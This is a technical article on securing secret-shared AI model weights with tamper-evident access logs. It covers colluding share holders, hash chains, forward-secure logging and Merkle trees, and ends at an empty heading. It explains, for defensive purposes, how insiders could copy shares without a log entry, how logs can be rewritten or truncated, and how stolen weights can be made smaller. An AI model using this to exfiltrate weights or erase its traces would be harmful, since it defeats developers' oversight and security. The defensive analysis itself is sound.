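# Tamper-evident access logging on servers that store secret-shared model weights

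## Secret-shared model weights and the records of who reads them

Tamper-evident access logging records who opened a piece of data, in a form that exposes any later change to the record. Here, the data are the weights of a large AI model, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model free of its developer's restrictions. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief would otherwise need only the computing power for inference (running the trained model) and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

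One way to guard model weights against theft is to let no single organisation have a copy. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, splits a number into shares that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. A developer can split every weight this way and store the shares on servers controlled by separate organisations, the share holders. The model stays secret as long as the holders keep their shares apart. If they secretly combine them, the stored files don't change, so any evidence has to come from elsewhere, and a record of who read each share is one of the few possible sources.

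### One weight, two shares

Suppose a weight is 37 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. The developer draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and gives it to server A. Server B gets 37 − 82 = −45, which is 55 modulo 100. Adding the shares gives 82 + 55 = 137, which is 37 modulo 100, the original weight.

Server A's share, 82, reveals nothing about the weight. If the weight were 12, B would hold 30; if it were 90, B would hold 8. Each of the hundred possible weights fits exactly one value of B's share, so A's share gives no reason to favor any of them, however much computing power A has. The same is true of B's share, 55. Working systems use a far larger modulus. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models across two servers, scales each number by a power of two, rounds it to a whole number and computes modulo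 2^n.

The threshold is the number of shares needed to rebuild the weights, which is two out of two in the example. Shamir's scheme allows a threshold t below the number of holders n. The developer picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each holder one point on it. Any t points determine the polynomial, but t − 1 points give no information about the secret. With a threshold of three among five holders, the model survives the loss of two servers, but three dishonest holders can steal it.

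### Passive pooling

Passive pooling here means that holders secretly copy and combine their shares while appearing to follow the agreed protocol. In the example, A sends 82 to B over a private line and B adds 55. Both servers keep their shares and answer later requests as before. According to *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024), the party that dealt out the shares cannot tell that the collusion happened unless it can listen in on an unprotected channel between the holders, and it certainly cannot prove it to a judge.

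The problem remains when the servers also run the model together, even though they then exchange messages that someone could inspect. A single multiplication shows why. Suppose the model multiplies the weight 37 by an input of 3, which is also split into two shares, 60 and 43. A helper has already given the servers shares of two random numbers, a = 12 and b = 90, and of their product c, which is 80 modulo 100. The servers subtract their shares of a from those of the weight, and their shares of b from those of the input, and jointly reveal the results, 37 − 12 = 25 and 3 − 90 = 13 (modulo 100). The product is c + 25b + 13a + 25 × 13 = 2811, or 11 modulo 100, which matches the last two digits of 37 × 3 = 111. Each server can compute its own share of that sum. *SecureRouter* (2026), a system for routing queries between models under encryption, relies on the same step.

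The servers send each other only fragments of the 25 or the 13, which the random numbers 12 and 90 disguise. Suppose server A copies its share, 82, to a spare disk before the multiplication starts. Copying doesn't change the share, the random numbers or the input, so every message stays the same, and no test of the messages can reveal whether A copied its share.

The copying also does not break the rules under which cryptographers prove such systems secure. The usual assumption is that the parties are "semi-honest": they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they hold. Under *SecureRouter*'s threat model, they may inspect their own memory. The proofs do require that the number of curious parties stay small, and Ma and colleagues assume that at most one of the two servers is corrupt. The proof depends on the servers not colluding, but the protocol has no way to check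 this.

Cryptographers have tried to make leaked shares prove who leaked them. Dziembowski and colleagues explain why it fails to have the developer sign each share so that A's signed share in B's hands proves that A leaked it. A can remove the signature before sending the share. The holders can also feed their shares into a joint computation that outputs only the secret, so neither ever has the other's share. And a developer colluding with one holder could frame another, because the developer made all the shares and knows them.

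Traceable secret sharing instead tries to identify servers that sell their shares. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2022) addresses a server that sells its share in disguised form with "no fear of being caught", and aims to give that server some risk of exposure. Investigators examine a program that the buyer has built from leaked shares and trace it back to the sellers. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) considers only coalitions below the threshold, on the ground that a larger coalition can rebuild the secret unaided and leaves no meaningful target for tracing. The approach therefore does not cover holders who pool enough shares to rebuild a model.

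The snitching scheme of Dziembowski and colleagues can, under some conditions, expose share holders who collude to reconstruct the weights. It makes reconstruction depend on a large number of hash computations (a hash is a short fingerprint of data) that one machine can do quickly but mutually distrustful machines cannot feasibly do jointly. At least one colluder therefore ends up with a proof of the collusion, which it can give to a judge, such as a blockchain program that confiscates the others' deposits. The scheme deters collusion because each party fears that another will betray it. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) state in a follow-up that the guarantee holds as long as no large coalition of mutually trusting parties exists, but two companies with a shared interest in a stolen model may well trust each other. The intended uses are also mostly sealed bids and delayed transactions,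 which become public after a while, whereas a developer would want weights to stay secret for as long as they are worth stealing.

### Shares at rest and shares in use

How much a record of reads could reveal depends heavily on what the servers do with their shares. In one arrangement, the servers only store them. The vendor private.me sells such a product for model weights. It cuts the weights into chunks, splits each chunk into threshold shares, attaches a keyed checksum to every share and spreads the shares over several locations. When someone needs the model, it verifies the shares and rebuilds the weights. Reads are rare in this arrangement. A server might hand over its share for a deployment, a migration or a backup, and an auditor could ask for the reason behind each read.

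The machine that rebuilds the model holds the complete weights, and a log on the share servers does not record what happens on that machine. The checksums detect altered bytes, but copying a share alters none, so a stolen share can still pass its integrity check.

In the other arrangement, the servers hold their shares in memory and run the model jointly, as in the multiplication above, so no machine ever holds the complete weights. However, each server now reads its share routinely. It needs its share of every weight in a layer to compute that layer, so if the model uses all its weights for every token (a word or part of a word), the server reads its entire share for each token. An operating system can log when a program opens a file, but it does not ordinarily log when a program reads its own memory. The log may therefore contain a single entry, from when the program loaded the share, even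 if the program read the share millions of times over the following weeks. Even logging every pass would help little, because a pass in which the program also secretly copied the share would produce the same entry as any other.

The size of the shares makes copying them somewhat easier to detect. A modulus of 2^64 requires 8 bytes per parameter, so each share of a model with one trillion parameters takes up 8 terabytes (TB). Two servers together hold 16 TB, for a model that would take up 2 TB in ordinary 16-bit form. Moving 8 TB over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes about an hour and three quarters, long enough for somebody watching the network to notice. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it limits the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments because this makes copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect.

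Holders stealing the weights don't have to copy their full shares, though. If they know that every weight in the modulo-100 example lies between 0 and 9, they need only the last digit of each share. A weight of 7 split into shares of 82 and 25, for instance, can be recovered by adding 2 and 5. Similarly, if the weights fit in 16 bits, the holders need to copy only the lowest 16 bits of each 64-bit share, which reduces 8 TB to 2 TB. Less precise copies would be smaller still. RAND pointed out that models perform decently with 4 bits per weight, and advised anyone setting limits on outgoing data to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the size in memory. These figures matter only if the copy travels over a network that somebody else can observe, and a holder could carry out a disk instead.

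### Whether anyone stores weights this way

Researchers are building the joint-computation arrangement at modest scale. Ma and colleagues report that *FuseFSS* runs BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the best earlier system of its type. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a two-party system that won its track of a 2026 privacy competition and makes predictions in under 10 milliseconds on average. Both systems are designed mainly to hide the user's input from the servers. The drug system's weights are public. The weights in *FuseFSS* are public by default, although its method also works with layers whose weights are secret-shared. *SecureRouter* aims to protect the weights, but it splits values between the user and the model's provider rather than among independent custodians.

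Frontier models are much larger than anything in these tests. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018, and that delays remain orders of magnitude longer than in ordinary inference. PUMA, the first system to evaluate a model with 7 billion parameters, took about 5 minutes per token with three servers, or more than eight hours for a hundred-token answer.

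A related approach avoids some of that overhead. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) explores training and running a model across many participants so that none of them ever has the full weights. Each participant handles a subset of the model, which performs part of the computation and carries information about the model. A single secret share, by contrast, is indistinguishable from random digits.

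No frontier developer is publicly known to store its weights as secret shares. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists ten notable controls on weight security, including hardware keys, network segmentation and central monitoring, but not secret sharing. The list includes the abbreviation "2PC", which cryptographers use for two-party computation, but Anthropic uses it to mean that a second employee must approve a request for access. The list is ten months old, and Anthropic has since published another risk report, which the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reviews. For OpenAI, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions encryption of weights at rest and in transit and approval by several people. RAND's detailed benchmarks for weight storage also rely on encryption, isolated networks and specialised hardware, which, like the developers'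 controls, protect a complete copy of the model.

A developer might be using secret sharing without having announced it, since developers withhold some details of their security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has redactions, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections, and so does the security section of the February report. In *Security*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the speaker could give only a personal estimate of how well the leading laboratories protect their weights, because none of them states it publicly. On the present record, though, secret-shared weights are a design that could come into use, so evidence about logging access to them has to come from logs that protect other things.

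### What a log would have to establish

A read here is any act that gives someone a usable copy of a share. The simplest case is opening the file. If the holder keeps the share encrypted, releasing the decryption key also counts, because that 32-byte key unlocks all 8 TB. Copying the server's memory or disk counts too.

People want three things from a log of such acts, and a system can provide one without the others. Integrity means that nobody can change, reorder or remove an existing entry without detection. Hash chains and Merkle trees, which fingerprint a sequence of records, make such tampering detectable. Completeness means that every read has an entry. Suppose a share server has three reads in a month, but its log has only two entries, both genuine and unaltered. The log has perfect integrity but is useless for investigating the third read. An investigator can't detect the gap from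 the log alone, because the two entries would look the same if only two reads had occurred.

Attribution links a log entry to a person. At its most basic level of security, RAND calls for a log of which account accessed the weights and when. An account does not always identify a person, because colleagues share passwords, intruders steal them, and automated services read files under accounts that belong to nobody in particular. RAND therefore forbids shared accounts at that level. At the next level, it calls for storage that accepts new entries but no edits, which protects the log's integrity, and for regular searches for stray copies of the weights. The searches are needed because the log can be incomplete. If researchers have copied the weights to another server, the log on the original server will not cover what happens to the copy.

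### The four readers

How far any of these properties holds depends on who is reading, because the reader sometimes controls the log.

When an intruder breaks into a share server, the holder's software writes accurate log entries until the intruder gains root access, which is full administrative control of the operating system. The intruder can then stop the software, feed it false events or delete the local log file. Entries the server has already sent to another machine survive, and they may include the break-in. This is the most favourable case for logging because the holder, as the victim, wants the log to be accurate.

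The holder's own administrator has root access as part of the job. Unless the organisation has put the log under someone else's control, the administrator also runs the log that should record their own reads. Anthropic's requirement of a second employee's approval addresses this risk. But the company's standard for its more capable models leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, and defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

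Staff of a cloud provider can reach a share from outside the holder's system. If the holder rents its server as a virtual machine, the provider runs the hypervisor, the software that controls the virtual machine's memory and disks. The holder's log sits inside the virtual machine, and a read from outside need not produce an entry there. Any record of that read would belong to the provider, which decides what to log and what to show its customer. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* has already raised this concern about unsplit weights. It argued that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, since Anthropic serves its models through all three companies' cloud platforms. The choice of provider matters even more with secret sharing. If A and B rent from the same company, that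 company can reach both shares, so the threshold of two is effectively a threshold of one. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude this situation from their scheme, since a single party that controls enough shares already has the secret and needs no accomplice.

The holder organisation acting as a whole is the reader that matters most for pooling. It owns the server, employs the administrators, chooses the logging software and keeps both the log and any keys that sign its entries. Its managers can have the share copied at a time and by a route that the software doesn't log, without breaking in or falsifying anything afterwards. Separation of duties among the staff doesn't prevent this when the instruction comes from senior management. Controls that work well against a rogue administrator, such as sending entries to a second machine or requiring two signatures, are ineffective here if the second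 machine and the second signatory belong to the same organisation.

Comparing the holders' logs does not reveal passive pooling either. Pooling requires at least a threshold number of organisations in this position, and each keeps its own log. An auditor who collected the logs of A and B after they exchanged 82 and 55 would find that both logs were intact and consistent with each other and with the protocol, and that neither contained an entry for the copy.

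## How cryptography protects log entries from later change

Anyone with root access can edit an ordinary log file, so the entry for a read may be gone by the time an auditor checks the log. Cryptographers have developed a series of designs that expose such edits, but none of them can reveal a read that was never logged.

### Hash chains

Suppose that server A logged four reads of its share in March.

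| Entry | Date | Account | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | deploy-1 | deployment |
| 2 | 9 March | admin-2 | none |
| 3 | 17 March | backup-1 | backup |
| 4 | 28 March | deploy-1 | migration |

A hash chain ties these entries together. It uses a hash function H, such as the widely used SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. H is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. The server starts from a fixed value h₀, computes the following hashes and stores each one beside its entry:

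- h₁ = H(h₀, entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)
- h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4)

Suppose admin-2 edits entry 2 so that it names backup-1 instead. Anyone who recomputes h₂ gets a value that differs from the stored one. If admin-2 also replaces the stored h₂, the stored h₃ no longer matches, because the server computed it from the old h₂. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 causes a similar mismatch.

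However, H is public and the chain contains no secret, so if admin-2 controls the whole log, they can edit entry 2 and recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ in a fraction of a second. The new chain is as valid as the old one. An auditor can detect the change only by comparing the new h₄ with a copy of the old h₄ that admin-2 couldn't reach.

Systems with this weakness are still appearing. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (August 2026) describe software that screens AI-generated plans for editing the human genome and records its decisions in a hash chain. In the released version, the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it. They acknowledge that this administrator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain, so the chain detects accidental damage and unprivileged tampering "but not a privileged rewrite". Detecting such a rewrite would require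 an outside copy of the latest hash. The software can send the hash to a second party, but the release does not provide one.

Once someone else has the latest hash, detecting changes to the log requires few further assumptions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on the security of AI-controlled robots, analyses this as a game. The attacker gets the full log, may change, delete, insert, reorder or cut off entries, and wins if the altered log still matches the outside copy of the hash. The attacker's chance of winning is negligible as long as H is collision-resistant and every entry has an unambiguous encoding. If the encoding were ambiguous, two different entries could have the same hash, and an attacker could swap one for the other. For example, a server that simply joined the fields of an entry would write "ops123" both when account ops1 read share 23 and when account ops12 read share 3.

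An outside copy covers only the entries that existed when the server sent it. If server A sends its latest hash to the developer at the end of each month, admin-2 has three weeks to rewrite the entry of 9 March. The simplest remedy is for the server to send each entry as soon as it writes it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that a server with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine can do this without special cryptography. They designed their scheme for servers that connect only occasionally.

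### Keys that the server erases

A secret key can help protect entries between contacts. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. *BioFirewall* can optionally compute the chain under a key, which stops an attacker who can edit the log file but doesn't have the key. But an attacker with root access can usually read the key from the server's memory and recompute the chain as before.

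In the late 1990s, cryptographers got around this by changing the key after every entry. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining the goal, which is that an attacker who obtains the current key still can't alter earlier entries undetected. In the scheme of Schneier and Kelsey, the server and a trusted machine, which here would belong to the auditor, first agree on a secret key A₀. The server then computes three values for each entry j:

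- Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, entry j), which continues the hash chain
- Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), which is the tag
- Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), which is the next key

It then erases Aⱼ. A₅ is a hash of A₄, so nobody can feasibly recover A₄ from it. An intruder who gains root access after entry 4 therefore finds only A₅. To edit entry 2, they would need A₂ to compute a new tag Z₂, and A₃ and A₄ to compute new tags for entries 3 and 4. The auditor kept A₀ and can use it to derive every key and verify every tag. The full scheme also encrypts each entry under a key derived from Aⱼ, so the intruder can't read the old entries either.

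The auditor has to verify every tag. Schneier and Kelsey also described a quicker procedure, in which an assistant checks the public chain and the trusted machine verifies only the last tag, but Ma and Tsudik found an attack on it. The intruder edits entry 2, recomputes Y₂, Y₃ and Y₄ (which needs no key) and leaves the old tags in place. The intruder then writes a fifth entry and uses A₅ to give it a valid tag over the altered chain. Z₅ passes, so the edit goes undetected until the trusted machine gets the whole log and tests Z₂.

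The scheme also fails if the server doesn't really erase its old keys. *SealFS*, a Linux file system, doesn't derive keys, but it also depends on erasure. The administrator generates a long random file and keeps a copy on a USB drive in a safe place. The server uses each piece of the original file to authenticate one write, then overwrites that piece. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021), in *SealFS*, call secure deletion "arguably the weakest point of the system", since it is hard to guarantee that a modern disk has no remnant of the old data. On a rented virtual machine, a snapshot of the memory could also preserve a key that the server later erased.

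The log is also less useful for settling a dispute, because anyone who has A₀ can compute all the keys. The auditor could therefore forge the log as easily as verify it. If the developer is the auditor and accuses holder A of an unexplained read, A can reply that the developer invented the entry. Jason Holt later adapted the Schneier and Kelsey design to digital signatures, which let people verify an entry without being able to create one.

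### The forward-authenticity game

Cryptographers state what these schemes achieve as a game between an attacker and the logging system. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, give a version that covers several earlier systems as well as their own, Nitro. They use a running tag T, which the server updates with each entry, so that Tᵢ covers entries 1 to i. The game goes as follows:

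1. The attacker chooses the entries M₁, …, Mₙ. In practice the server would write them, but giving the attacker the choice makes the test harder to pass.
2. The game draws a random initial state S₀ and key K₀. It processes the entries in order, and after each one it updates the tag, replaces the state and key, and stores a value Xᵢ that it derives from the tag.
3. The attacker takes over the server and receives the current secrets Sₙ and Kₙ, the current tag Tₙ and all the stored values X₁, …, Xₙ.
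4. The attacker presents a log M′₁, …, M′ᵣ and a tag T′.

The auditor, who knows S₀ and K₀, computes the correct tag T* for the log the attacker presented. The attacker wins if T* = T′ and any original entry is missing or changed, meaning that r < n or (M′₁, …, M′ₙ) ≠ (M₁, …, Mₙ). The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning, and a system has forward authenticity if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Adding entries after Mₙ doesn't count as a win, because an attacker who has Sₙ and Kₙ can always do that.

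### Cutting off the end of a log

Some systems that resist edits fail this game because an attacker can truncate the log by deleting the most recent entries. Suppose the server stores its running tags unencrypted, so that Xᵢ = Tᵢ. To hide the read of 9 March, the attacker deletes entries 2, 3 and 4 and presents entry 1 with the old tag T₁. The auditor computes the tag for entry 1 alone, gets T₁ and accepts the log. Zhao and colleagues show that this attack always succeeds against KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores its tags this way.

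Ma and Tsudik, who named the truncation attack, found that the schemes of Bellare and Yee and of Schneier and Kelsey were both vulnerable to it. Schneier and Kelsey had expected the trusted machine to detect missing entries. The intruder can't continue or close the shortened log, because both require a valid tag and the intruder no longer has A₂. But until the log is due to close, the trusted machine has no way to determine how many entries it should contain. A log with no entries after 3 March would look suspicious on a busy web server, but a server that only stores a share can normally go weeks without a read.

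Ma and Tsudik solved this by keeping a single tag for the whole log and erasing each earlier version. The intruder then finds T₄ but not T₁, and can't work out T₁ from T₄. But one altered entry makes the entire log fail verification, and the auditor can't tell which entry was altered.

Zhao and colleagues instead keep some of the earlier tags but encrypt them. Their construction uses two keyed functions, F and G, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. ⊕ stands for combining two strings of bits so that combining with the same string again undoes the effect. For entry i, the server computes:

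- Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ G(Kᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ), which adds the entry to the running tag
- Xᵢ = Tᵢ ⊕ F(Sᵢ₋₁, 2), which is the encrypted tag
- Kᵢ = F(Sᵢ₋₁, 1) and Sᵢ = F(Sᵢ₋₁, 0), which replace the old key and state

The intruder would need S₀ to recover T₁ from X₁, but the server has overwritten S₀. The auditor has S₀ and can recompute every Xᵢ from the log. If the final tag is wrong, the auditor looks for the last stored value that matches, and every entry up to that point is genuine.

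An attacker's advantage against this construction is provably at most the advantage of distinguishing F from a random function, plus the corresponding advantage for G, plus the 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit tag. The proof therefore needs F and G to be good pseudorandom functions. The security game also assumes that the server permanently overwrites old secrets, that the attacker cannot read the server's kernel memory before gaining root access, and that the server processes each entry before the attacker takes over.

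Truncation is simpler to detect if an outsider can keep a few bytes. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues observe that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain", so their verifier can take an outside record of the number of entries along with the latest hash. If the developer knows that A's log had four entries on 28 March, it can tell that a log with only one has been cut short. Such a record is a checkpoint, a short authenticated summary that commits the log to its contents so far. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on autonomous AI agents, includes a proof that a keyed chain with such checkpoints exposes truncation. The proof doesn't cover entries written after the latest checkpoint, which an attacker can still remove.

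A sound scheme can also fail because of the program that verifies it. Journald, the logging service that most Linux distributions install by default, has had an optional forward-secure "sealing" feature since 2012. It seals the log at regular intervals with a key tied to the time of day, then destroys the key. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found that intruders could have defeated the feature since its introduction. An intruder could write false entries with past dates and seal them with a current key, because the verifier didn't check whether the key was too recent for the date. The verifier also didn't check for gaps between sealed periods, which allowed truncation. A third flaw let an intruder hide entries from anyone who viewed the log through a filter.

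Version 255 of systemd, the software suite that includes journald, fixed the forgery and truncation flaws. The developers may not have thought them serious. According to the Linux company SUSE's entry for the truncation flaw, they reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. SUSE itself rates the truncation flaw's severity as low.

Sealing the log at fixed times would suit a share server well. If the server adds a seal every 15 minutes, whether or not anyone has read the share, deleting the end of the log also removes seals the auditor expects to find. Ma and Tsudik dismissed writing entries at a fixed rate because it wastes capacity on a busy machine, but 96 short records a day use very little capacity on a server with a few reads a month.

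### Holders who control the server from the start

These protections assume that the server was under honest control at first and was compromised later. That assumption is reasonable for an intruder and sometimes for a rogue administrator, but not for a share holder that has decided to pool its share. The holder has root access before the first entry is written, so it can save S₀ and K₀ and later compute a valid tag for any log it likes.

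Forward authenticity gives no protection against an attacker who controls the server from the start. This attacker takes over when n = 0, so there are no earlier entries to delete or change. The attacker therefore can't win the game, and the theorem remains true even though it protects no entries. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no security measure can protect entries made after an attacker has gained control, since the machine will then record whatever the attacker wants. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a 2006 email in which Kelsey repeated the point, writing that cryptographic audit logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the ...".

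Schneier and Kelsey considered devices whose owners might want to cheat. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that a customer carries and a bank inspects from time to time. The wallet's tamper-resistant casing is supposed to keep the customer away from the keys, and the bank uses the log to detect whether the casing has failed. A server in the holder's own data centre has no such casing unless somebody installs hardware that the holder can't open.

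Even without such hardware, an outside copy of the log's latest hash stops a dishonest holder from later changing the entries it covers without being detected, but it matters who keeps the copy. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that logging machines regularly exchange their latest hashes and enter them in each other's logs, so that rewriting one log would contradict the others. On share servers, this would work only if some of the holders stayed honest. If three of five holders conspire, the other two still have the old hashes, but if the threshold is two out of two, both holders must be in the conspiracy and no honest holder has a copy.

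### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain against outside copies of its earlier hashes takes more work as the log grows. Suppose an auditor has the hash from when A's log contained six entries, and now receives a new one for eight. To verify that the new log extends the old one, the auditor must go through every entry added since the sixth. This is easy for two entries, but a log of every disk access on a large server could gain millions between audits.

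*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree. It also changes the assumption about the server that writes the log, treating it as untrusted from the first entry, which is closer to the situation with share holders. The server signs a checkpoint after every addition, and auditors check it by demanding proofs that its checkpoints agree with each other.

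The log uses a version of the Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs. In a log of eight entries, N(3) is the hash of entry 3. Hashing N(3) and N(4) together gives N(3–4). In the same way, N(1–2) and N(3–4) give N(1–4), and N(1–4) and N(5–8) give the root, N(1–8). The root depends on all eight entries, so the server only needs to sign the root and the number of entries.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. For entry 3, the server sends the entry and three hashes: N(4), N(1–2) and N(5–8). The auditor then:

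1. hashes entry 3 to get N(3),
2. combines it with N(4) to get N(3–4),
3. combines N(1–2) with that to get N(1–4), and
4. combines that with N(5–8) to get N(1–8).

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log at that position. To substitute a different entry 3 without changing the root, the server would have to find a collision in the hash function.

A consistency proof shows that a log has gained entries without any change to the earlier ones. When the log had six entries, its root was the hash of N(1–4) and N(5–6). To show that the eight-entry log extends it, the server sends N(1–4), N(5–6) and N(7–8). The auditor combines N(1–4) with N(5–6) and checks that the result is the old root. The auditor then combines N(5–6) with N(7–8) to get N(5–8), combines N(1–4) with that and checks that the result is the new root. If the server has altered entry 2 since then, the new tree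 has a different N(1–4), and neither the old value nor the new one produces both roots.

The number of hashes depends on where the old log ended. Going from four entries to eight takes one, N(5–8), because the auditor already has N(1–4) as the old root. Going from three to eight takes four: N(3), N(4), N(1–2) and N(5–8). Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the internet standard for these logs, a consistency proof for n entries needs at most log₂ n + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. The standard also requires one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that a dishonest operator can't present a pair of hashes as an entry.

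Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of one billion entries, slightly less than 2³⁰, an inclusion proof needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 31, or 992 bytes. With a hash chain, proving that an entry is in the log requires a hash for every later entry, which would average 16 gigabytes for a billion entries. Crosby and Wallach gave a similar comparison for 80 million events, where a chain might need 800 megabytes and their prototype returned 3 kilobytes.

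This efficiency is useful if many holders record their reads in one log. A share server with a few reads a month doesn't need it, because an auditor could download its whole log in seconds. A Merkle tree also lets a holder prove that one entry is in the log without disclosing the rest. In the example, the auditor who verified entry 3 saw three hashes but none of the other seven entries. A holder might accept that more readily than handing over a full record of its operations.

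### What the proofs assume about auditors and holders

Crosby and Wallach proved a property they call historical consistency. Once an auditor has verified a consistency proof between two checkpoints, inclusion proofs for the same position under both checkpoints must lead to the same entry. The result assumes that nobody can forge signatures or find hash collisions. It also requires at least one incorruptible auditor. Each checkpoint must be examined by some auditor, because a logger that can predict which checkpoints will go unexamined can tamper with the entries they cover. Auditors must also compare the checkpoints they have received, or the logger could show each of them a different log, which is the split-view problem that witnesses are meant to prevent.

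Crosby and Wallach assumed that every root came from an actual list of entries, but a dishonest logger could sign an arbitrary number as a root. Dowling, Günther and colleagues later dropped this assumption in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*. They proved that a logger still can't present two different lists of entries for one root, or a valid consistency proof between two logs when the later one doesn't begin with the earlier one. Both results require only a collision-resistant hash function. They also proved that, if signatures are unforgeable as well, a dishonest monitor can't frame an honest logger for omitting an entry the logger had promised to include. A holder that distrusts the developer might care about that guarantee.

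Combining these methods now adds little delay and costs little money. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records the actions of AI agents using a hash chain, Merkle trees and checkpoints on a public blockchain. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds per event, and publishing a checkpoint for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

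Those settings would not suit a share server. At three reads a month, a batch of 100 would take almost three years to fill, and until then the holder could rewrite every entry in it. But $2.30 paid for 1,000 checkpoints, so publishing one after every read would cost about a quarter of a cent each time.

If outside parties held frequent checkpoints, holder A could no longer alter the 9 March entry later. But it could still have written "backup" as the reason when it made the entry, or made no entry at all. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Dowling and colleagues leave out cases in which someone fails to act.

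Certificate Transparency handles omissions better because the party that submits an entry usually wants it in the log. Browsers are expected to reject unlogged certificates, so a website's certificate authority submits each one and gets back a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. If the entry never appears, the promise is evidence against the log. Crosby and Wallach similarly rely on clients to insert their events correctly and to pass the resulting checkpoints to auditors. When a holder secretly reads its own share, the client and the logger are the same organisation, and nobody outside it expects the entry.

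## Why a log can miss a read, and how reading can be made to require an entry

Mark Ryan's *Making Decryption Accountable* (2017) starts from the observation that someone who has both an encrypted file and its key can decrypt the file without anyone else being able to tell. Decryption is arithmetic on a private machine. It changes neither the file nor the key, and it sends no message. If server A stores its share unencrypted, reading it doesn't even require a key.

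A read is logged only if some software writes an entry for it, and the holder of the share chooses that software. If holder A reads its share from a copy of the disk and logs nothing, the entries, hashes and checkpoints are the same as if the read had not happened. An auditor's verification uses only these, so it gives the same result either way, even with a stronger hash function or more frequent checkpoints.

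To make unlogged reads impossible, the system must withhold something the holder needs for reading until the log has an entry for that read. This is called accountable decryption. Ryan compares it to the sealed envelope he left his parents when he went out as a teenager, which said where he was going. They could open it if he failed to come home, and he could see afterwards whether they had. Decrypting a file leaves no mark on it like the tear in an opened envelope, so the evidence has to come from a log.

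### A device that decrypts only after an entry

Ryan's design puts the decryption key in a small hardware device, and the key never leaves it. The device also stores H, the root of the most recent version of the log that it has seen. The log is a Merkle tree, so its maintainer can prove that an entry is present and that the log has only grown. To decrypt something, the holder:

1. asks the device for H,
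2. adds the decryption request to the log, which now has a new root, H′,
3. gets a proof that the request is in the log with root H′, and a proof that this log extends the one with root H, and
4. gives the request, H′ and both proofs to the device.

The device verifies the proofs, decrypts the file, and replaces H with H′. If the entry contains a hash of the encrypted file, whoever encrypted the file can look for that hash in the log and learn that someone has decrypted it.

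The maintainer could still create a split view by showing the device a log that contains the request and showing the developer a log that omits it. Auditors can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints, but a device in the holder's building can't reliably take part in that comparison because the holder controls its connections.

Ryan addresses this with a second function, in which the device accepts a value that nobody could have predicted and signs it together with its current H. An old signature would therefore contain the wrong value. The value might combine random numbers from the users, or be the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. A developer could send a new random number every week, get back a signed H, and demand proof that H is consistent with the developer's own view of the log.

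The holder could still decrypt unobserved by refusing to pass on the number or by blocking access to the log. But the developer would know it had been shut out, and Ryan advises users in that position to assume the agreement has broken down. With an ordinary log, the developer might get no such warning, because the holder can hide a read and still cooperate with every request from the auditor.

The guarantee depends on the device, which Ryan suggests should be made by a coalition of companies from several countries, all with reputations to protect. He also limits the claim to detection, leaving other controls to govern who may request a decryption and what they may do with the result.

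### Trustees and formal definitions

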